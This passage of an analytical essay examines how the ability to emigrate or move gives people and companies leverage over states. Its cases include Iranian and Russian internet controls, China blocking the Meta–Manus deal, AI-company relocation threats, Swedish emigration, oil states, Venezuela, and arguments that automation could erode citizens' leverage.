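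The two studies are consistent, since people used to censorship may not miss what they have never read but will go to some trouble to regain an app they use every day. Iran has repeatedly blocked popular apps, which helps explain why so many Iranians use VPNs.

The effect on Iranian politics is harder to determine. In Maleki's survey, 25% said they had joined the January protests, which would be about 14 million people. Because the survey reached people through VPN services, it cannot show whether using a VPN made anyone more likely to protest, and 62% of the protesters mentioned prices and corruption. The state's behaviour may be better evidence. It disabled even its own domestic network at the height of the protests, evidently because it considered letting people communicate more dangerous than the economic damage from a shutdown.

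### Russia's lists of permitted sites

Russia has found a less costly way to restrict internet access. From the spring of 2025, regional authorities often switched off mobile internet, saying that Ukrainian drones used it to navigate. Home broadband usually stayed on. That September the government introduced a list of sites that would still work during the shutdowns, including state services, large Russian shops and the social network VK.

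The objection that Iran's guilds raised to Internet Pro is weaker in Russia, because shops and customers can both reach the permitted sites. Russia can restrict people to permitted sites because it has large internet companies of its own. In Iran, only 24% of users rely solely on domestic social platforms.

Russia also restricted private messaging. In August 2025 it blocked voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September new phones had to come with Max, a Russian messenger without the end-to-end encryption that WhatsApp uses. In February 2026 it blocked WhatsApp altogether and slowed Telegram. Supporters of the war complained about the Telegram slowdown, and they had more influence than most users because the state needed the service for its soldiers at the front.

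### Leaving a state without moving

Some technologists expect virtual exit to become much more powerful. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg predicted that encrypted money would put wealth beyond tax collectors' reach, so governments would have to treat the rich as customers and compete for them even if they never moved.

Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, went further in *The Network State* (2022). He proposed that people with shared values first form an online community, then build an economy around cryptocurrency, buy land in different countries, and eventually win diplomatic recognition. He drew on Hirschman and saw such communities as a way to leave a failing system instead of fighting over it.

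The idea is most plausible for someone like a programmer in Isfahan who works for foreign clients and takes her pay in stablecoins. She withholds taxes and savings from the state as well as attention, so d could be large for her. If enough people did the same, a ruler might have to offer them something.

But her income stops when the state cuts the internet, and she needs an exchange or a willing buyer to convert her tokens into money for rent. Encryption also protects her money far better from a thief in another country than from police who can arrest her and demand her password. Membership of an online community would not get her out of prison, and it would get her across a border only if other states accepted its passport.

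Existing states already govern nearly all land, so moving to a new jurisdiction on land does not solve the problem. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán with its own regulations and low taxes, was among the most advanced attempts to build one. It depended on a Honduran law that Congress repealed in 2022 and the Supreme Court declared unconstitutional in 2024. Its investors responded by claiming nearly $11 billion under an international trade treaty, so they also relied on an agreement between existing states to defend the zone.

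## AI companies and researchers: who can move and who is held back

Virtual exit gives most people little leverage because the state still has their work. Leading AI researchers should have more, since governments want what they build and companies abroad would gladly hire them. In Clark and colleagues' game, L (the value to the state of a citizen who stays) is very high for these researchers, so a believable threat to leave should win concessions. But a high L also gives the state a strong reason to stop them from leaving. In 2026 China stopped some of its best AI engineers from leaving and blocked the sale of a company that had already moved abroad.

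### What an AI company can take with it

| Part of the company | How easily it moves | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Within weeks, if another country gives them visas | Exit bans, visa rules, family ties |
| Legal seat | Within months, mostly through paperwork | Reviews of foreign investment, taxes on leaving |
| Model weights | Within minutes or hours | Export controls, unless the company has already published them |
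| Chips | By air, if the owner has a licence | Export controls, mostly American |
| Data centres and power supply | Hardly at all | Years of construction and waiting for a grid connection |
| Access to capital markets | Only if investors' governments allow it | Investment bans |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. A fast office connection of 10 gigabits per second can send a model with a trillion one-byte weights abroad in about 13 minutes. Serving a model to millions of customers takes large data centres, which cannot be flown abroad. A data centre that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses about as much electricity in a year as 800,000 American homes.

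AI staff have the most leverage when another employer already has the computers they need. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit and follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and owned the data centres that OpenAI used. Altman was back within five days. This shows how much an AI company needs its staff, but not what they could win from a government, which can stop people from leaving the country.

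### Manus: a company that had already moved

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. Engineers in Beijing developed the early version. In mid-2025 the parent company, Butterfly Effect, moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, and that December it announced that it was joining Meta, for a reported price of at least $2 billion. It was among the easiest AI companies to move, because it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and relied largely on models that other companies had trained, so it had no giant data centres to leave behind.

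Manus may have been escaping American rules more than Chinese ones. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, points out that the United States largely bars its investors from Chinese AI, and that the US Treasury was reportedly examining the American firm Benchmark's investment in Manus. A Singaporean company could also hope to buy advanced chips that American export controls keep out of China.

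In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would check whether the sale of Manus to Meta complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). On 27 April the state planning agency announced that the government had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's one-sentence report, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), gave no reasons. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under rules dating from 2021.

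China's legal basis for forbidding an American company to buy a Singaporean one is not obvious, but Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese lawyer, offers a plausible reconstruction. The relevant Chinese law covers foreigners who invest in China "directly or indirectly" and allows no appeal. The decision refers to the "Manus project" instead of the shares of a particular company, so the government apparently treated the product, the technology and the team as one project that had begun in China and remained under Chinese jurisdiction wherever the owners registered the company.

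A legal theory alone does not bind a company in California, but China had more practical means of pressure. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, had been unable to leave China since March. Chambers, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that officials had only advised them to stay, and that the Commerce Ministry denied knowing about it. The difference may not have mattered much to the founders, because officials who give such advice can also impose a ban. Meta also risked losing revenue from advertisers based in China, which came to about $18 billion in 2024.

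Both companies gave way, and Beijing made no public concession. In August Manus told users that it was separating from Meta and would delete some of the data they had created since the takeover. It became independent again on 1 September with its founders in charge. Earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, reportedly bought it back for $2 billion (Caixin, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*, 2026). In October the parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital (AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026, gives the sum in Singapore dollars). It was also building a product team for the Chinese market, and advertised 17 jobs that month, all in Beijing (凤凰网, *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局*, 2026).

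Beijing probably blocked Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI startup Manus mainly to deter other companies from following it. Someone briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was meant to stop similar deals, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, is quoted as saying the lesson is "if you start in China, you stay in China".

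Founders could also decide not to start in China. Suppose a company costs 10 to build there and 30 to build abroad, and an American buyer would pay 100 for it while Chinese investors would pay 60.

| Founder's plan | Profit if the sale to Americans goes through | Profit if Beijing blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Build in China, then move and sell | 90 | 50 |
| Build abroad from the start | 70 | 70 |

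Once a founder expects Beijing to block the sale, she does better by leaving before she has built anything. The order keeps her in China only if Chinese investors pay enough. If they offered 85, she would make 75 at home and stay. The $500 million that Manus raised suggests that a founder held back in this way can still do well, although the investors may have paid for a product that was already famous.

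China's defenders appeal to fairness. Chambers describes teams that use the country's cheap engineers, electricity and data to build a product and then sell it to a large American company. The Soviet government justified its diploma tax on similar grounds, but a tax would have let the Manus sale go ahead, whereas China prohibited it. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, says that AI companies may still expand abroad, though that may be true only of companies that remain Chinese.

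### Travel limits on AI staff

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were advising leading AI researchers to avoid the United States. By 2026 some of them needed permission for any trip abroad. Bloomberg reported in May that the rule covered top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, some university researchers and staff of state companies (정, 2026, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*), but requiring private employees to get permission was new.

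On 28 September Bloomberg reported that officials had begun to extend the requirement to the families of some founders and executives in AI and chipmaking. Their spouses and children now need approval even for a short holiday.

These reports rest on unnamed sources, and China has published no list. The sources described a system of approvals, not a complete ban, and said the government planned to extend it to more people. It is unclear whether every restricted employee's family needs permission. Officials began requiring approval months before the September exit rules gave them an explicit legal basis for doing so.

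Restricting the travel of researchers' families makes it safer for the state to let the researchers travel. Suppose an engineer values a job in California at 10 and living with her husband and children at 15. She gains by staying in California if they can travel with her, but if they have to remain in Hangzhou, staying leaves her 5 worse off, so she comes home after her conference. China gets the benefit of her trip with little risk of losing her. Her family loses the freedom to travel, even though they may know nothing about AI.

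So far the researchers seem to have complied. No public protest or concession has been reported, although companies may have raised pay privately to keep people content. Russia, by contrast, relied mostly on benefits to keep its programmers after 2022.

The Chinese approach has a drawback that will take years to appear. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave, while the government still thinks it can spare them.

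China may restrict overseas access to its AI models as well as the movement of the people who build them. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) describes meetings in which officials discussed limiting access with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. The government could limit access to future models, but Chinese companies have already published the weights of many earlier ones, and it cannot remove copies from foreign computers.

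### Anthropic and the invitation from Austria

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to the American company Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both. Customers abroad thus lost a paid service because of a decision by a government they could not vote for.

In response, an Austrian state secretary wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, proposing that the EU explore hosting Anthropic, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). Reuters reported the appeal on 28 June, in an article carried by The Express Tribune. The models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

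There is no good evidence that Washington reopened access because it feared losing Anthropic, although the timing might suggest it. Anthropic made no known threat to move. Austria could not host the company by itself, and the EU had not agreed to anything. Knudsen (2026), in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, doubted at the time that a move was realistic.

A company in this position has to obey such an order before contesting it, because moving abroad is difficult. Anthropic's staff, investors and computing capacity are mostly in the United States. Europe has far fewer large data centres, and the best chips for new ones come from American designers, so the US government could withhold them. Sending the weights to Vienna would also have been an export, presumably of the kind the order restricted.

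Anthropic has other ways to argue with the government. Earlier in 2026 it had sued the US government after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Manus's owners had no such option. In the June episode Anthropic complied and the government later relented, but why officials did so is unclear. Foreign customers, American businesses and Anthropic's lobbying could each have mattered more than an Austrian letter.

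### Threats to leave Europe and California

AI companies have threatened more openly to leave democracies. In May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, accused him of blackmail. Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it later opened an office in Dublin.

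OpenAI's threat to leave Europe was weak because leaving would have hurt the company more than obeying the law. If a company makes $500 million a year in Europe and the law costs it $50 million a year, it would lose $450 million a year by leaving. Moving its headquarters would not help, because European law applies to companies with customers in Europe, wherever they are based. Chambers recalls that in 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, even though American regulators had been willing to allow it with limited conditions.

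OpenAI publicly backed down, but it had also lobbied officials privately. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had asked them in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat them that way, but this result cannot be credited to OpenAI's threat, because the company had made its request before the threat.

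A company's threat to withhold one product is easier to believe than a threat to leave, because the company would lose less by carrying it out. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models for handling images and text from the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act and making it easier to train models on personal data. Meta wanted changes of this kind, but so did many European companies and the American government, so it is impossible to say how much Meta's boycott contributed.

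Companies can move more easily between American states than between countries, because their staff need no visas and their customers may never notice. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. His stated objection was that it regulated models by size instead of by how people used them, but he opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he had probably considered the risk that some would leave.

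A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The leading companies stayed. This could mean that the threat to leave was empty, or that it had already made the second law milder.

OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 gave California more leverage, because the state's attorney general supervised the charity that controlled the company. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving California if he blocked the plan, which OpenAI denied. That October, the attorney general agreed not to oppose it, subject to conditions on safety and the charity's control. Altman said he had told him that OpenAI would not threaten to leave. The company remained in San Francisco.

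### A check on governments, or a way around voters?

The case for letting AI companies leave is the one Montesquieu made for merchants. A government that can lose a valuable company has a reason to follow its own rules, and the company's customers and employees may also benefit. This pressure ought to discourage orders that give no reasons and permit no appeal, like the one against Manus.

However, a company can also threaten to leave over a safety law that an elected parliament has debated for years. Most of the people the law protects cannot move to another jurisdiction if they dislike the result. If legislators weaken the law to keep the company, its owners in effect get more of a say than voters. Other governments may then compete by offering weaker rules, and the harm from a dangerous model would spread beyond the country that attracted the company.

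Whether a company's threat to leave is worth protecting depends partly on what else the company can do. When the US Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business, the company took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled against it and explained why. TikTok survived in the United States through a joint venture in which its Chinese parent kept less than 20%. Companies with access to independent courts, newspapers and legislators lose relatively little if they cannot threaten to leave. Companies in China would lose more, but their government is also better able to take that threat away.

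AI companies also would not necessarily use their leverage to help anyone else. Manus's owners wanted to sell their company and OpenAI wanted lighter rules for its products, but neither was bargaining for free speech or fair trials.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, but the Pentagon found other companies to do the work.

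## Oil states and automated states: rulers who do not need their citizens' work

People who can emigrate have leverage largely because a country's whole workforce is much harder to replace than one contractor. Oil has already let some rulers do without their citizens' work, and AI might let others do the same. The easiest way to judge how much leverage people could lose is to look at a country whose employers did need the workers who were leaving.

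### Sweden: emigration and the people who stayed

About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the average population over the period, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. Karadja and Prawitz (2016), in an early version of *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, describe landowners who worried about losing labourers and others who worried about losing conscripts. Politicians repeatedly proposed restricting emigration but never did so. In 1913 a public commission recommended political reforms to make ordinary people want to stay.

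Places that lost many emigrants may have differed from others all along, for instance because their landlords were unusually powerful. In the 2018 version of their paper, Karadja and Prawitz address this by using frosts that ruined harvests in parts of Sweden during the growing seasons of 1864 to 1867. A ruined farmer near the ports of Gothenburg or Malmö could get to America more cheaply than one far inland, so the same frost drove out more people near a port. The early emigrants sent tickets home, and the differences in emigration between municipalities lasted for decades. Karadja and Prawitz adjusted separately for the frost and for the distance to a port, and used only the combination of the two to estimate the effect of emigration.

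| Outcome in a municipality | Increase in emigration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of unions and the Social Democratic Party, 1900–20 | Doubling | Up 2.3 percentage points |
| Participation in the general strike of 1909 | 10% | Up 0.32 points |
| Left-wing vote, 1911–21 | 10% | Up 1.2 points |
| Turnout, 1911–21 | 10% | Up 0.8 points |
| Welfare spending per person, 1919 | Doubling | Up 40% |

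The Cato Institute's review, cited earlier, attributes the membership figure to a 10% rise in emigration, but the paper ties it to a doubling.

The welfare result is the most relevant to entrenched regimes. Until 1919 a rich Swede could cast up to 40 votes in a local election, so the local elite still controlled municipal budgets in 1918. Municipalities with more emigration were already spending more on welfare that year, probably because the elite was making concessions to people who could leave.

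Swedish employers fired and blacklisted union members, and the chance to emigrate made that threat less frightening. One organiser who had lost his job said there were "only two places in the world for us, Ljusne or America". By 1890 the municipalities with high emigration were not significantly smaller than others, because fewer of their people had moved within Sweden and women had more young children. This makes it more likely that workers gained from being able to leave, and not just from a lasting labour shortage.

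Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) disputes these results in a comment also called *Exit, Voice and Political Change*. He finds no relationship after changing the control variables, the measure of emigration and the way statistical uncertainty is calculated. Karadja and Prawitz had answered an earlier draft in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom’s “Exit, Voice and Political Change”* (2020), arguing that his method discards most of the variation that makes the comparison possible. The dispute is still open, so the sizes in the table are less certain than they look.

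Employers also found ways to manage with fewer workers. Farmers in high-emigration areas bought more draft horses, which pulled new labour-saving machines. *Mass Migration and Technological Change* (Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz, 2022) found that emigration led to more patents. An earlier version, cited by the American technology policy institute ITIF (2020), put the increase at 6% for every 10% more emigrants. When workers threaten to leave, employers therefore have a reason to develop machines that make the threat weaker.

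### When scarce workers lose the right to move

Workers can also lose their freedom because they are scarce. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, argues that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together. Suppose a family farming its own plot produces 10 units a year. Nobody can hire that family for less than 10, so a landowner would make nothing by hiring it. If the state forbids peasants to leave and the landowner can then give the family only 4, he keeps 6.

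Domar's main case is Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. The tsars were fighting long wars and paid their soldiers in land, which was worthless without people to farm it. Meanwhile, peasants were leaving central Russia for the better soil of the newly conquered Volga region. Great landowners favoured free movement because they could outbid smaller ones for peasants. The soldiers could not compete, so they wanted peasants bound to the land, and the state gradually imposed this.

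Domar thought that population growth would eventually make serfdom pointless. If land is so crowded that another worker adds only 4.5 to the harvest, for example, a free labourer will accept about 4.5. The landowner would gain only 0.5 by forcing him to stay, which may be less than the cost of catching runaways. Peasants then become free, Domar writes, "provided they stay poor". People may therefore be free to leave because their work is worth little to a master.

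The Black Death does not fit this theory well, because it left England with too few people for its land after 1348, yet serfdom did not return. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky suggest that scarcity makes forced labour more valuable to the landlord but also improves the worker's alternatives, such as a job in a town, and that either effect can be the larger. Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, tested this with records from 11,349 villages in Bohemia in 1757. Villages with more land per worker owed more forced labour, though the effect was modest. Bohemia's towns were too weak to offer serfs much of an alternative, and the crown stopped landlords from competing for serfs.

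Swedish workers could legally emigrate to America. Domar could not say when a government will side with the landowners, because his model takes politics as given. But a ruler who needs workers has a reason either to treat them well or to stop them from leaving, as East Germany did. That reason is much weaker when the ruler doesn't need their work.

### Living on oil

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil, and little from taxing its people. It needs some engineers, pipelines and a port, but training a shopkeeper adds almost nothing to its revenue.

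Oil states differ greatly in how they treat ordinary citizens. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog explain Oman's generosity by the threat of revolt. Its sultan had fought against a long rebellion in the province of Dhofar, so Omanis won their clinics through voice backed by weapons, and emigration had little to do with it.

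Before it had oil, Equatorial Guinea also had a ruler who needed workers. Under Francisco Macías Nguema (1968–1979), perhaps a third of the population fled. Cocoa was the main export, and most of the plantation workers were Nigerians. When Nigeria took them home in the mid-1970s because they were being mistreated, Macías forced his own citizens to work on the plantations. His government also got rid of boats to stop people escaping by sea. His nephew Teodoro Obiang overthrew him and has ruled ever since. Oil companies arrived in the 1990s and brought many of their own specialists, so Obiang has never needed to force people to grow cocoa to pay his guards.

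The Gulf monarchies rely mostly on foreign workers. In Qatar roughly seven out of eight residents are foreigners, and for years a foreign worker could not leave the country without an exit permit approved by his employer. An employer who had paid to recruit a builder from Nepal did not want him going home halfway through the job. After years of pressure from unions and the United Nations' labour agency, Qatar dropped the requirement for most workers in 2018 and for most others, including domestic workers, in 2020. Employers could still require up to 5% of their staff to get permission before leaving. Saudi Arabia dropped its own requirement for most private employees in 2021, but not for domestic workers. Consistent with Domar's argument, the state restricted the people whose work it needed, while it gave its own citizens subsidies and government jobs.

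Until 2019, a Saudi woman needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad. *The Intelligence Curse* links the kingdom's reforms for women to its plan to rely less on oil. A government that expects to need women's work has more reason to treat them well, although the travel reform also followed a series of embarrassing escapes.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross reports that developing countries with oil were 50% more likely than those without it to have autocratic rulers. Oil lets rulers keep taxes low, spend freely on supporters and hide how much money they have.

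Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied to earlier versions of this argument in 2011. Countries with oil may have had autocratic rulers for other reasons, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect in general. Venezuela helps show why this method matters, because it relied on oil for four decades after 1958 and was a democracy throughout.

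Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen answered in 2014 that Haber and Menaldo had mixed two periods. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit, so rulers gained little from oil. Ross and Andersen found that oil did make democracy less likely after governments took over their oil industries.

This reply is persuasive, because a dictator cannot pay his police with money that a foreign company keeps. But oil does not turn every country into a dictatorship, and it probably protects autocrats who are already in power when the money arrives. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, for example, had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

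### Venezuela: a quarter of the people gone

Nearly eight million Venezuelans live abroad, equal to about a quarter of the country's 2015 population, according to a platform led by two United Nations agencies. Most left after 2015. President Nicolás Maduro, in office since 2013, still survived large protests in 2014, 2017 and 2019. In July 2024 the opposition published tally sheets showing that its candidate had beaten him by about two to one, but the electoral authority declared Maduro the winner and the candidate went into exile. Only about 69,000 Venezuelans abroad had been able to register to vote, so emigrants could not tip the result as Moldovan emigrants did that autumn.

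Maduro stayed in power through mass emigration even as his oil income collapsed. Venezuela's oil production fell from about 2.4 million barrels a day in 2015 to roughly half a million in 2020. He kept the army's loyalty, and his government handed out food parcels that poor families could not risk losing. American sanctions, poor maintenance and a lack of skilled staff all cut production. In 2003 the previous president, Hugo Chávez, had dismissed about 18,000 oil workers after a strike, and many of them took their skills abroad. A few thousand oil engineers therefore mattered far more to the government than most of the other emigrants.

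In the end, American forces removed Maduro, seizing him on 3 January 2026 (EconoTimes, *Machado Calls for 2027 Vote, Questions Transparency of Venezuela Oil Deal*, 2026). His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and made more than 50 senior appointments in her first six months (Fermín, *A seis meses de la extracción*, 2026). The United States now supervises the income from Venezuela's oil sales, according to La Verdad's *Machado respalda presidenciales para el 24 de julio de 2027* (2026).

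An opponent can evidently cause a regime more trouble by coming home than by staying in exile. The Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado returned in late October and called for a presidential election in 2027. On 29 October Rodríguez promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but set no date (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*). La República's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026) says that Machado's return had made the question of elections more urgent. Prieto Amador (2026), in *Machado regresa a una Venezuela donde Trump y Delcy Rodríguez ya se repartieron el poder*, thinks she upset a transition that Washington wanted to keep slow and controlled.

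Rodríguez has also asked emigrants to return, promising "great opportunities", according to Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez pide a los venezolanos en el exterior regresar al país* (2026). Efecto Cocuyo's *Alto comisionado de ACNUR habló con Delcy Rodríguez sobre retorno de migrantes* (2026) reports that she discussed returns with the head of the UN refugee agency in October. The government got by without these people for years, but repairing an oil industry takes engineers, and the American government, which now supervises the oil money, also wants Venezuelans to go home. Rodríguez may be trying to please Washington more than the emigrants.

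### What the AI argument says

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine extend the oil comparison to AI. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. If AI does most of the work, a government can live on taxes from AI companies and gains little by paying for schools or hospitals. Drago and Laine suggest watching where government revenue comes from. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

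Drago and Laine expect AI to free rulers from needing their citizens more completely than oil has. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to prepare for when it will need its people. AI keeps improving, and it could also replace officials and soldiers. Omanis won better treatment because they could rebel, but Drago and Laine think that AI surveillance would detect most plots and that cheap drones would defeat an armed uprising. They also point out that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear could withdraw them once the fear has passed.

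*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a selfish ruler. It argues that states serve people partly because people vote and partly because states depend on their work, taxes and military service. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police. As AI takes over these jobs, a state can drift away from what its people want through many separate decisions, each of which saves money or helps it keep up with a rival. In the worst case, nobody is in charge because people have handed the important decisions to AI systems.

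Neither argument is mainly about emigration, but *The Intelligence Curse* does apply the idea of exit to companies. Silicon Valley firms offer high pay and free meals because their engineers could go to a competitor, and the firms would stop if they no longer needed engineers. The exit game can extend this reasoning to countries.

### The exit game when people are worth less

In Clark and colleagues' game, the state has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, and L is what her staying is worth to the state. Leaving is still worth E = 0.5 to her and complaining still lowers her payoff by 0.2, so only L changes here.

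| Value of the citizen (L) | What she does | She gets | The state gets | Most it would pay to shut the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Complains and wins | 0.8 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | Leaves without complaining | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | Leaves without complaining | 0.5 | 1 | Nothing |

With L at 0.4, the state would have to give back something worth 1 to keep a citizen worth 0.4 to it, so it would ignore her complaints. She knows this and leaves without complaining, though the state would slightly prefer her to stay. If L is below zero, the state is better off if she leaves.

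As her value falls, her treatment worsens suddenly rather than steadily. If L drops from 3 to 1.5, the state still gives in and she notices no difference, but if it drops from 1.1 to 0.9, she loses everything she could have won by complaining. People in different jobs would reach that point at different times. Translators might lose their leverage years before electricians, who might see no reason to protest until they lost theirs too.

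### What one resident is worth to a ruler

L stands for several things that can be counted separately. A rough annual value is

V = taxes + service − public spending − political risk

Service means work for the army and the state. Political risk is the expected cost of the trouble a person might cause. The amounts below are invented and are given in dollars per resident per year.

| | Before automation | Automated, generous ruler | Automated, neglectful ruler |
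|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 6,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Service | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Public spending | −5,000 | −5,000 | −300 |
| Political risk | −1,000 | −200 | −500 |
| **Value to the ruler** | **2,000** | **−4,000** | **−200** |

Suppose residents want a benefit that costs the ruler $1,500 per person. Before automation, he would pay this to keep a resident worth $2,000 to him. After automation, neither kind of ruler would pay it to keep residents from leaving, though the generous one might still provide the benefit out of kindness or because voters insist.

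The generous ruler has a stronger financial reason to want people to leave, since each departure saves him $4,000, compared with $200 for the neglectful ruler. He might offer people money to go, while the neglectful ruler would hardly notice their leaving. Equatorial Guinea is closer to the neglectful case, and Oman to the generous one.

East Germany let its pensioners, who drew benefits and no longer worked, leave fairly easily. An automated dictatorship might come to see most of its working-age people the same way.

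These are averages, and the people who leave differ from the average. The formula also leaves out the machines' suppliers. An automated state needs chips, electricity and data centres, and *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that their owners will stay valuable. A dictator who imports his chips could ignore his citizens but still have to listen to a foreign supplier, much as Rodríguez has to listen to Washington.

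### Other reasons to keep people in

Rulers have wanted people for more than their work, and some of these reasons would survive automation.

Drones can replace infantry, but a ruler must trust whoever controls the drones. He may prefer a large army of men who watch one another to a small team of programmers who could turn the drones against him. If so, conscripts would keep some value to him.

A leader who does not need citizens' work may still want crowds, voters and a country that looks successful. This gives citizens some leverage, but mainly when they leave publicly and in large numbers, because one person leaving quietly on a tourist visa does not embarrass the leader.

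China stops people from travelling to pressure their relatives abroad into returning, and East Germany took money for releasing prisoners. Neither practice depends on the person's work. Such hostages are worth a lot to the ruler, but this doesn't improve their treatment, because he can forbid them to leave.

**Fear of exiles.** In 2018 Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. Saudi Arabia had no economic need of him, but he was writing for an American newspaper. Suppose a critic would do the ruler $3,000 of harm a year from abroad and $5,000 at home. The ruler is better off letting him leave. If AI surveillance reduces the harm he can do at home to $500, the ruler is better off taking away his passport. AI could thus lead a regime that used to expel its critics to keep them in the country instead.

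Some people would become more valuable to an automated state, such as the engineers who maintain its AI systems. China already makes some of its AI staff ask permission to travel. A state that depends on a few thousand people can watch each of them closely, which the tsars could not do with millions of peasants.

More people may be in that position for a while. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model in which wages rise as automation begins, because the remaining human tasks are bottlenecks, and then collapse before the last task is automated. In those years, workers who can still do something machines can't would be unusually hard to replace. They could win a lot by threatening to leave, but a ruler would also be tempted to stop them from leaving, as the tsars did with the peasants. They would need to secure any rights they wanted to keep, and make them hard to repeal, before wages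 fell.

### Fewer places to go

Automation would also affect the countries that emigrants want to enter. West Germany signed a recruitment agreement with Turkey in October 1961, two months after the Berlin Wall cut off its supply of East German workers. It stopped recruiting in 1973, when the oil crisis threatened jobs. Many countries have similarly admitted migrants when employers needed workers and restricted entry when jobs were at risk. If machines did the work, employers would have little reason to ask for migrants.

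Leaving would also be worth less to migrants. Earlier, the value of trying to leave was E = 0.7p − 0.2, where p is the chance that another country will admit the citizen. With p at 50%, E is 0.15. If she could no longer find a job abroad, life there might be worth only 0.4 more than submitting, instead of 0.7, and E would fall to zero. If p then halved as well, E would be −0.1, and she would stay even if her government left the border open.

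Countries might still admit migrants whose work they no longer need. A country that AI had made much richer could afford to support more newcomers, and the legal duty not to send refugees back into danger does not depend on whether they can work. Families would still want to bring in their relatives. But most of these migrants would cost the host country money, at least by fiscal measures, and voters have often objected even to migrants who brought in more than they cost. Countries might compete for rich migrants and specialists and turn away nearly everyone else.

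### If human work keeps its value

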